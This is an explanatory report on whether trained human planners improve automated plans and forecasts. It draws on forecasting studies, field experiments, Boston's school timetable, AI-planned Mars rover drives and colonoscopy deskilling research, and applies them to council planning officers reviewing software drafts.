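The harm at the manufacturers came from a minority of increases that were so large and so wrong that they outweighed the rest in the average error. A typical increase was harmless or slightly helpful, since raising a forecast there cut the median error from 20.2 to 17.6 per cent.

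The manufacturers' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points across the 7,405 forecasts they changed. If the companies had let planners only lower forecasts, the improvement across the same forecasts would have been about 9 points, more than twice as large. Fildes and Goodwin say it would have been over 20 points, but that figure is an average over the lowered forecasts alone.

The retailer's figures look very poor partly because its planners often weren't trying to predict sales. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 so that the shops would rarely run out, and call the result a forecast. Some of what was counted as error was spare stock that they wanted. Fildes and Goodwin still criticise the practice because the planners had never worked out how much spare stock was worth paying for, and because another manager could easily mistake their figure for expected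 sales.

Larger changes were more likely than smaller ones to go in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' increases, 55 per cent of the smaller half went in the right direction, compared with 74 per cent of the larger half. For reductions, the figures were 63 and 79 per cent. This is probably because managers will notice if a big change goes wrong, so a planner makes one only when she has good information. A later case study of a supply-chain company found a similar pattern, according to *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020), a post by SAS, which sells forecasting software. Only 51.3 per cent of all changes improved accuracy, and fewer than 45 per cent of the smallest ones did.

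The four companies' data are from 2003 to 2005, and their software was poor even for its time. At the retailer, repeating the latest sales figure was more accurate than the software's forecast. Planners with better software have fewer large errors to correct, so their changes might help less today.

### Information and noise

A planner's change helps when she has relevant information the software lacks, such as the date of a promotion or a road closure. Otherwise, she is reacting to the same sales history the software has already used, and much of the variation in that history is random.

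A planner's changes improve forecasts on average only if her knowledge removes more error than her guesswork adds. If the software's error (forecast minus actual sales) is e and the planner changes the forecast by a, the new error is e + a, and its square is e² + 2ea + a². Suppose the software is 100 units too low and the planner, who knows about a promotion, adds 80. The squared error falls from 10,000 to 400. Now suppose she has no information and moves each forecast up or down by 30 units on a hunch. Her changes are unrelated to the software's errors, so 2ea averages zero over many forecasts. But a² is always 900, so she raises the average squared error by 900.

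People change forecasts without information for reasons that have little to do with the product. Fildes and Goodwin watched review meetings and thought forecasters made some of the tiny changes to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that staff change more of the forecasts that come up early in a meeting than of those that come up later. This is only an anecdote, but the software's errors are unlikely to follow the order of the agenda.

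Fildes and Goodwin also describe the illusion of control. People who put skill and effort into an activity tend to believe they control its results, even when much depends on chance. It is also easy to invent an explanation for any change in sales. A planner might say that sales rose before one price increase because customers were stocking up, but didn't rise before the previous one because interest rates put customers off. Planners who can always explain past changes this way may feel sure that they can predict future ones.

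A planner who has the right information may still use it badly. *Use and misuse of information* (2016) describes experiments in which forecasters adjusted forecasts for products that were about to go on promotion. They knew the average sales increase from past promotions, which would have been a good starting point, but other facts about the products distracted them from it, and they predicted too small an increase. This is the opposite of the optimism in the four companies, so a company can't assume that its planners aim too high.

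The largest recent analysis of changed forecasts, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), pooled public data on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, though results varied between the six data sets. Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while large reductions did well. The paper found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. More often, they seemed to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

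Planners sometimes have information about costs rather than demand. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets of one chain. Store managers consistently placed some orders earlier than the software advised. Their incentives may differ from the software's goal of minimising cost, or they may think the software has missed something. For example, a program that counts only the cost of holding stock has no reason to move an order from Saturday to Wednesday, but a manager may do so to let staff fill the shelves before the weekend rush. The researchers used the managers' habits to infer what the software left out and to design a better ordering method.

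A planning officer who has visited the site, like a planner who knows about a sales promotion, may have information the system lacks. She adds some of it when she corrects a PlanAssist draft because the side window it describes is now bricked up. But if she recommends refusal because the last two extensions on the street caused complaints, she may be reacting to chance variation.

### Two experiments with car parts

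Planners choose which forecasts to change, so ordinary company records can't show what would have happened without that choice, but a field experiment can. For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha worked with a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software identified parts that particular stores should stop carrying, and its merchants, who manage the product range, could overrule it and keep them. For each of 4,397 parts, the retailer followed the software in a random 15 per cent of the stores and the merchants in the rest.

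The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. They raised it for growth-stage products, whose sales were still climbing, but lowered it for mature and declining ones. This is likely because past sales are a poor guide to demand for a growing product. A part for a recent car model may hardly sell until the cars are old enough to break down, but a merchant who knows how many of them are on the road can anticipate the demand. When a part has sold steadily for ten years, the software can estimate demand from its sales record without a merchant's help.

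The second experiment had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) also studied a chain that sells spare parts, but this time merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. For comparison, the algorithm ran without human changes for some products. Letting merchants change the forecast raised profitability by 4.92 per cent on average.

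The two results may be compatible. In the first experiment, merchants replaced the software's decisions with their own. In the second, merchants supplied what they knew about demand and left the calculation to the algorithm, so they had less opportunity to do the calculation badly. But this explanation is still a guess, because nobody has compared the two arrangements on the same products, and the merchants made different decisions in each experiment.

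The web appendix to the second study supports the idea that the merchants held real information. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele calculate that the merchants' changes on their own added 2,361 to the variance of the forecast errors but removed 4,130 by cancelling some of the software's errors, so the variance fell by 1,768. Accuracy again improved most for growth products. The average squared error for the 521 parts in that group was 61 per cent lower when merchants could change the forecast. Accuracy for the other 16,955 parts was practically the same either way.

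The experiment is better evidence than the pooled data of how human changes affect profit, because it measures profit and compares similar products with and without those changes. But it covers one chain with 24 merchants, while the pooled data cover several companies.

Even in the successful experiment, the merchants wasted much of their effort. About 97 per cent of the net gain came from the fifth of products with the highest gross margin (sales multiplied by the profit on each unit), and changes to products between the 20th and 40th percentiles lost money. The merchants could have left some 14,000 of the 17,476 products alone and kept nearly all the benefit. Among established products, however, they changed about 79 per cent of those in the lower-margin half and 82 per cent of those in the upper half. This analysis was done after the experiment, so a company that wants to limit changes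 to its most valuable products should first test that rule on new data.

Forecast value added would have missed some of this because it counts units, so an error of ten on a cheap washer weighs the same as an error of ten on an expensive alternator. In the experiment, the merchants' changes raised profits more for products from large suppliers than for others, although the forecasts for those products were not clearly more accurate.

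### Experiments in other kinds of work

Many experiments, mostly outside supply chains, have tested whether a person and a computer together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision, as a planner does at sign-off.

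On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. This second difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). If results follow a bell curve, a typical result from the combination would fall at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results. Results varied a lot around this average.

When people alone did better than the AI alone, the two together did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both effects. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues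 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice, while people who are bad at it reject good advice and accept bad advice.

On this evidence, an officer's changes could improve the software's recommendation if the officer judges lost light better than the software does, but would probably do harm if the officer judges it worse. To tell which applies, a council would need to know how well PlanAssist performs without an officer, and nobody has published that.

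If the law or the ministry requires a human decision, the council can't use the software alone. The right comparison is then between an officer with the tool and an officer without it, rather than between the combination and whichever of the two does better alone. In the experiments, people did better with the tool than without it, by 0.64. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this use of the figure.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers released an update restricted to generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers. The update includes 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again trailed the better of people alone or AI alone, this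 time by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI working alone, so the second figure comes from a small part of the data. The researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have misread some experiments. Still, the main finding was the same for generative AI as for the mostly older AI in the first analysis.

The update also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The new finding is a correlation, and other features of the experiments in the update might explain it. However, it is consistent with the second car-parts experiment, where the merchants handled the forecast and the algorithm handled the stock.

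### Rules for changing a plan

Blocking small changes, which are often wrong, did not reliably reduce errors when Fildes and colleagues simulated it for the four companies. They cancelled the smallest half of all changes in data they had set aside for testing. For the manufacturers' lowered forecasts, the average error rose from 29.8 to 36.0 per cent, because many of the cancelled reductions were in the right direction but too small. For their raised forecasts, it rose from 42.5 to 45.1 per cent, because the damage came from large increases that the rule left in place.

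The better argument for blocking small changes is that it saves time. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. If half the changes make no useful difference to accuracy, staff could spend the time those changes take on other work. Blocking small changes wouldn't suit building applications, where a correction of 30 centimetres may put an extension over the legal limit.

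Another approach is to let planners make any change they like and then correct for their habits. Fildes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each company's earlier data to estimate how much weight to give its planners' changes. On the later data, the model cut the average error of forecasts that the manufacturers' planners had raised from 42.5 to 32.9 per cent, about the same as ignoring the planners (32.3 per cent). Planners had already greatly improved the forecasts they lowered, and the model improved those slightly more. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets also found that a correction for bias worked in their pooled data. Both results are calculations on past forecasts, and planners who knew about the correction might put in less effort or exaggerate their changes to cancel it out.

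Many researchers and managers favour requiring a written reason for every change. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Three had software with a space for notes, but staff used it so irregularly that they couldn't explain their past changes from it. Fildes and colleagues recommend that planners pick a reason from a standard list, but didn't test whether this reduces bad changes. It would at least let a company calculate the value added by changes made for each reason. If changes marked "promotion" reduced errors and those marked "looks too low" increased them, the company could keep the first reason and remove the second from the list.

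Planners at the four companies could hardly learn from experience, because their screens didn't clearly show past errors. Showing planners their own record is another possible remedy, but it may not be enough by itself. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept changing forecasts even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and losing them money.

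A planner's record also has to be long to show whether her changes help. If 55 of her last 100 changes helped, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so she might be skilled or might be guessing. A supermarket planner could collect several thousand results in a year. A planning officer who handles a few householder applications a week, and changes fewer than a third of the drafts, would have only a few dozen, and someone would first have to decide which of those changes were right.

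## What a trained planner contributes beyond approval

Planners do much of their most useful work before a plan exists to approve or change. They decide what the plan should achieve and which limits it must stay within. They look for things missing from the data, talk to the people the plan will affect, and pick out cases that the usual rules don't fit. They also decide trade-offs between goods that can't be measured in a common unit, such as how much of a neighbour's light to give up for a family's extra bedroom.

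If this work goes badly, a computer can produce an excellent answer to the wrong problem. Boston's school district found this out in 2017.

### Boston's buses and school start times

Boston Public Schools spent $110 million on transport in the 2016 financial year, 11 per cent of its budget. Its *Transportation Challenge* invited outsiders to find more efficient bus routes and fairer school start times. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won, as the law professor Ellen Goodman recounts in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019).

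Boston's new bus routes were a success. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* outlines the algorithm, which assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes, and then assigns buses to the routes. The old method took ten people more than 3,000 hours, according to INFORMS's *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools*, while the algorithm took about 30 minutes. In the summer of 2017 the district cut its fleet by 7 per cent. Goodman puts the saving at $3 million to $5 million a year. The 74, an education news site, reported that the district was running nearly 400 fewer bus trips two years into the project.

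Start times affect bus costs because one bus can serve several schools in a morning if they open at different hours. The district wanted most high schools to start after 8 a.m., since research suggests that teenagers learn better when school starts later. It moved elementary schools earlier to keep transport costs down, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017). The model also had to share the best times fairly between racial groups, provide for children with special needs, and get young children home before dark.

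The new timetable did well on these measures. The Associated Press (2017) reported that it would raise the share of students in grades 7 to 12 who started at or after 8 a.m. from 27 per cent to more than 94 per cent. Families preferred a start between 8 and 9 a.m., but this was the most common slot only for white students, and only 39 per cent of them had it. The new timetable would give it to about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group.

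But 105 of the city's 125 schools would have to change their hours, according to WBUR (2017). Some children would start at 7:15 a.m. instead of 9:30, and Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018* gives 1:15 p.m. as the earliest finish. One father, quoted in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, said a 2 o'clock finish would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work.

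More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the new times. The MIT team noticed that most critics at a school committee meeting came from wealthier areas, but the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan because poorer households had less flexibility to adjust. The district had tested fairness by comparing start times, but the same start time can be much harder for one family than another. A parent who works fixed shifts may lose pay, while one with an office job can rearrange her day.

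On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times. He maintained in a letter that the schedule would have met the district's academic goal but had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (Dorchester Reporter, *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*). The district kept the bus routes and gave up as much as $15 million in further savings.

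### Would sign-off have prevented the failure?

The timetable passed verification because it met its specification, but it failed validation. Sign-off is supposed to catch such failures, yet the school committee voted for the plan unanimously, according to Boston magazine, and Chang publicly defended it as the most equitable choice for the whole system. They knew about the disruption, since district officials had reported that most schools would have to change their times, some by two hours or more.

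A trained school transport planner with the power to reject the timetable might have done better. She might have known, for example, how many parents relied on after-school programmes. But she would also have needed to know how families at each school would react to its new hours, and most families couldn't have told her before they saw the timetable. A parent may agree that teenagers need more sleep and still object when her six-year-old has to be at school by 7:15. The district had reached about 10,000 people through 17 community meetings and other outreach, but it hadn't made clear how the changes would affect children's days.

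The planner could have learned more by publishing a trial timetable and changing the specification in response to objections. Goodman suggests that the MIT team could have run the model again with more weight on keeping existing times, especially for families with children at different schools. The new timetable would have been less equitable, so somebody would have had to decide how much equity to give up.

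The same problem arises with money. Suppose a second timetable, invented here, saved $8 million and changed 40 schools, while the rejected one saved $15 million and changed 105. Let w be the amount the district would pay to spare one school a change. The value of each timetable is its saving minus w times the number of schools it changes:

- Rejected timetable: $15 million − 105w
- Second timetable: $8 million − 40w

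The two timetables are equal when w, the value of sparing a school, is about $108,000. At $50,000 the rejected timetable is better, and at $150,000 the second one is. A computer can find both timetables and calculate the break-even point, but the district has to choose w. The district would also need a better measure of disruption than the number of schools, since a ten-minute change and a two-hour one count the same.

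Consultation might not have saved the new start times. Goodman accepts that people who lose out will probably object to any redistribution, however well officials explain it. The protests also don't show that the old timetable was better. The teachers' union welcomed the withdrawal but called it difficult news for families who wanted later high school starts and for many schools that already ran from 9:30 until after 4:10.

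Bertsimas and Delarue report in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations* that in 2021 the district used an algorithm to compare the costs of several scenarios for assigning students to summer schools before selecting one.

### Giving people's strategies to the software

Planners can also help the computer search for a plan. Kim, Banks and Shah (2017) tested this in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users’ High-level Strategies* with 36 people, mostly students. Each had 30 minutes to plan flights for a group of passengers and another 30 to assign observations to satellites. A third worked on simple versions of both problems, a third on versions with quantities such as fuel, and a third on versions in which timing also mattered. The participants wrote down their plans and the strategies behind them, such as visiting each city at most once.

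The researchers translated the strategies into a formal language and gave them to planning programs as preferences, which a program may break at a price. It looks for the plan with the lowest total of

**cost of the actions + penalties for broken preferences**

The penalty for ignoring a whole strategy was 20 per cent of the plan's estimated cost. For a plan costing about 50 units, the penalty is about 10, so the program should ignore a strategy that would add 12. A strict rule would have forced it to follow that bad advice. The researchers then scored each plan on its original cost, without the penalties.

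| Problem | Software alone | Software with a person's strategy | People alone | Gain from the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, simple | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 | 1.7% |
| Flights, with quantities | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 | 13.0% |
| Flights, with timing | 806 | 707 | 656 | 11.5% |
| Satellites, simple | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 | −2.5% |
| Satellites, with quantities | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 | 15.9% |
| Satellites, with timing | 51 | 46 | 40.3 | 9.8% |

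The paper's headline gain, a 12.6 per cent reduction in cost, matches the average for the four harder problems. The average for all six is about 8 per cent. The strategies made no significant difference on the simple problems. In the simple satellite problem, the software had already found the best possible plan, so advice couldn't improve it.

People working alone beat the software on five of the six problems, even when the software had their strategies. But the researchers had chosen problems that people could reasonably solve in half an hour, and suspect that larger ones would overwhelm people. The programs also date from 2011 and 2012, so newer software might need less help.

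The researchers couldn't translate 19 of the 72 strategies into a specification, often because the wording was too vague, as in "pass by any bottlenecks". Another 15 depended on something the model didn't track, such as the number of times the satellites calibrated their instruments. A working planner may give equally vague advice at first, so someone may have to ask her what counts as a bottleneck.

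The participants weren't trained planners. The paper describes them as novices, although in MIT CSAIL's *Adding a splash of human intuition to planning algorithms*, Shah calls MIT students "the world experts in problem solving". An experienced flight scheduler might do worse than the participants on unfamiliar puzzles but know far more about how airports work.

### Software that checks and completes a person's plan

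A person can also write the plan while the software checks it and offers to fill the gaps. In *RADAR*, Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020) describe such a system for a fire chief who has to send engines and ambulances to a burning building. They tested the idea with a related program, iPass, which helps graduate students plan their degrees.

A degree plan has to satisfy many rules at once. The student must collect 30 credits, take certain courses before others, and find a committee chair who works in her specialism. *iPass*, by Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, describes a system of the same name that could check a plan and explain what was wrong with it, such as a chair from another field. It could also complete a half-finished plan.

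The 56 participants each made two plans, with 20 minutes for each. One group had no help, one had the checker, one had the suggestions, and one had both. Only the group with both was significantly faster than the group without help. In each group with suggestions, half of the roughly 14 participants, or about seven people, were happy with their plans, compared with six in the group with only the checker.

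Participants often asked for a suggested plan and then deleted many of its courses. Grover and colleagues think the plans didn't account for preferences that participants hadn't stated. For example, a student might avoid morning classes even though no university rule mentions them. Once the software handled the rules, participants' requests for improvements were more about personal preferences.

The study measured time and satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether the software led to better degree plans. In a conference poster, also titled *RADAR*, Grover, Sengupta and colleagues explain that they couldn't find enough fire marshals or NASA planners willing to take part. Students were a sensible substitute because they plan their own degrees, although only 18 of the 56 had submitted a degree plan before. But students mostly have to satisfy themselves, while fire chiefs and planning officers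 make plans that affect other people, whose preferences are harder to discover.

### Two drives on Mars

NASA's engineers have tried a similar division of work with the Perseverance rover. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover directly. Human planners normally mark out a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts following new instructions.

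Anthropic's Claude, a generative AI model, chose the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover in December 2025. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

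According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the simulation tested whether the commands would work with the rover's software, projected the rover's position and predicted hazards along the route. But a simulation can't predict a hazard that is missing from its data about the ground. Ground hazards are a real danger, since an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

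The engineers also had images taken from the ground, which the model hadn't been given. These showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the engineers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic, which has an interest in the model's success, describes their changes as minor. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* adds that the rover's drivers chose the first stretch of the second drive themselves, using images of the ground ahead.

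NASA JPL's announcement doesn't mention these changes. It says a model planned the route without human route planners, using the same imagery they rely on, which is hard to reconcile with the other two accounts. The drives are a good example of reviewers using information the model lacked, but if engineers give the model the ground images next time, their review might add less. The engineers estimate that the model would halve their route-planning time, but two drives are too few to compare its routes with human ones.

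The mission also limits in advance what the rover may decide for itself. Its self-driving software can choose a path only inside areas called "keep-in zones". With this software, the rover now covers almost all its distance without direct human intervention, according to *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026).

Another program on the rover makes scheduling decisions on the spot to save time and energy, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. The program has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). If the rover had to wait for someone on Earth to approve each decision, it would lose much of that gain.

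### What planning officers add to the written rules

Planning officers also work within limits that others set, but those limits leave them more to decide. English law requires councils to follow their development plan unless other relevant considerations outweigh it, so officers have to judge which considerations are relevant and how much each one matters.

PlanAI, a tool that summarises responses to draft local plans, leaves planners to weigh those responses. MHCLG Digital reports that in one trial it cut the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, although some councils took two to three weeks to prepare the data and refine the results. Officers had to notice the tool's faults themselves. Some of its first reports didn't distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few, and in Greenwich it linked some comments to the wrong policies.

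Officers do other work that is hard to write down as rules:

- They find out what an applicant needs, which may differ from what the drawings show.
- They notice things on a site visit that nobody thought to record.
- They negotiate changes that make a proposal acceptable.
- They decide what to do when two policies conflict.
- They recognise when an application that looks routine isn't.

In an invented case, the owners of a semi-detached house 7 metres wide apply for a single-storey extension across the whole back wall, 6.5 metres deep. The middle of the attached neighbour's living-room window is 3 metres from the boundary. Under the 45-degree rule of thumb, the extension may be 3 metres deep at the boundary, and a metre deeper for each metre further away. The proposal is 3.5 metres too deep at the boundary, so the software recommends refusal.

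The officer visits and asks why the owners need so much space. They want a ground-floor bedroom for a father who can no longer climb stairs, and had drawn a large kitchen beside it because the builder suggested one. She proposes that they limit the depth of the half nearest the neighbour to 3 metres and put the bedroom in the other half, which starts 3.5 metres from the boundary. The rule allows a depth of 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 metres there, so the bedroom can keep its full depth. The change preserves the neighbour's light and removes about 12 square metres of kitchen.

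A program could have found this shape if someone had specified that the bedroom mattered and the large kitchen didn't. The officer contributed by asking what mattered. If a drain had made the smaller design impossible, she would have had to weigh the father's need against the neighbour's loss of light, and better geometric calculations wouldn't have settled that.

A critic could reply that the family was lucky to get this officer. One of her colleagues might have refused the application without a visit, and another might have approved the original drawing out of sympathy for the father. Miley complains that outcomes in Irish planning depend too much on such differences. A fixed limit applies equally whoever handles the file, and the owners can read it before they pay an architect.

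Discretion can also favour people who are good at asking for it. An applicant with a planning consultant knows that a refusal may start a negotiation, while an applicant without one may give up. If officers make exceptions only for those who argue, applicants with similar cases will get different results.

Councils can reduce this unfairness without abolishing discretion. They could require officers to offer every applicant the same chance to amend a drawing, and to record their reasons for departing from a rule. If officers kept making the same exception, such as allowing a deeper extension on the side away from the neighbour, the council could write it into its policy. Software could then apply it to everyone, including applicants who would not have thought to ask.

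## Whether planners keep the skill to supervise

Planning officers usually learn to notice details such as a back wall that is newer than the rest of the house by seeing many ordinary extensions in routine applications. These are the applications councils most want software to handle. Supporters of universal sign-off therefore object that supervision by exception takes away the work through which officers learn to supervise. The objection also applies to sign-off, because an officer gets less practice from reading a finished draft than from writing one.

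### Bainbridge's argument

The classic version of this objection comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over if something goes wrong.

Her argument starts with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer couldn't specify well enough to automate, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

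An operator's skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge fades too, since people remember best what they use often. Operators also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching without practice can replace experience.

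Finally, the operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. The operator then needs more skill than usual and fewer distractions, but is out of practice and must first find out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm may not have that long.

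Watching the computer is difficult for a different reason. If a company can specify a decision completely, the computer will make it faster than a person can follow and will take more factors into account, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement would be good enough to check the computer's results.

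The last part of the argument applies better to airport gate controllers than to planning officers. A controller who takes over from the software during a snowstorm has minutes to work out where each aircraft is, but a planning officer has time to reread the file or visit the house before deciding.

Loss of practice is a more serious problem for planning offices, and it may take years to show. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators wouldn't have. Officers who review PlanAssist drafts in 2026 learned to assess applications without it, but a graduate who joins in 2028 may not learn to do so.

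Suppose six officers share the 720 small renovation applications that an average council receives each year. A new officer would assess 360 in her first three years. If software handled all but the fifth that it flagged, she would see only 72, and she would learn little from them about what a normal application looks like. Under sign-off she would still see all 360, but each would come with a recommendation, so she might get much more practice at agreeing with the software than at reaching her own view.

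### Doctors who worked with and without AI

Some of the best measurements of skill after AI assistance come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

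Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). Allowing for sampling error, the fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and less focused without it.

Other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas, and patients from the waiting list might have fewer to find. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. Adjusting for sex and age group made little difference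 to the result.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for five of the doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the other 14 fell only from 25.2 to 22.4. Rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The results from the days with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the doctors had only lost skill at working unaided, we might expect the AI to have made up for it. Either they were also looking less carefully on the days with AI, or something about the patients or the workload had changed.

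Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall in the Polish study (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that found direct evidence of lost skill only in that study, calls the result an early signal.

A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

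| Detection rate | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, during the same period | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's rate was significantly different from where it started. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had also gained well over a year of practice by the end, which could hide some loss of skill, and several of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

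Pedersen and colleagues point out that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the loss may fade once people work without AI for a while. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after a clinic adopted AI, and the doctors with the highest detection rates improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years for many reasons.

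These studies make a loss of skill plausible but do not show how large or lasting it is. Planning officers could be affected more than the Polish doctors, who still examined every patient themselves, because an officer who starts from PlanAssist's draft hands over most of the searching and a first attempt at the judgement. However, an officer's work depends less on constantly watching a screen, which may be what the doctors did less well.

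### Who is left to supervise

English councils would be relying on experienced officers at a time when they struggle to recruit them. In MHCLG's *Planning Skills and Capacity Survey 2026*, published in November 2026, the government's chief planner, Joanna Averley, says that departments are larger on average and find it somewhat easier to keep staff, but that recruitment difficulties remain widespread and senior and specialist roles are still under pressure.

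Earlier surveys show a similar improvement from a bad starting point. In 2023, 91 per cent of planning departments told MHCLG they had some difficulty recruiting, and 72 per cent had difficulty keeping staff. According to *LPA Planning Capacity and Capability Survey 2025*, a notice from IHBC, a professional body for building conservation, the share with recruitment difficulties had fallen to 79 per cent by 2025, although 93 per cent reported skills gaps. A ministry presentation, *Planning Capacity & Capability overview* (Waterhouse, 2026), puts the share with difficulty keeping staff at 44 per cent.

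Estimates of the shortage of council planners vary. *Planning staff shortages threaten 1.5 million homes target, warns union* (Eichler, 2026) reports research by the union UNISON that found one in ten council planning posts in England vacant. The Home Builders Federation, which represents housebuilders, found a larger gap in its survey of councils in England and Wales. The average council had fewer than 36 planning staff and needed about 44 (*New NPPF puts already under-resourced planning teams under further stress*, Housing Today). Both organisations want councils to hire more planners. The federation also says the shortage has grown, which could be true even though departments are larger, if their workload has grown faster.

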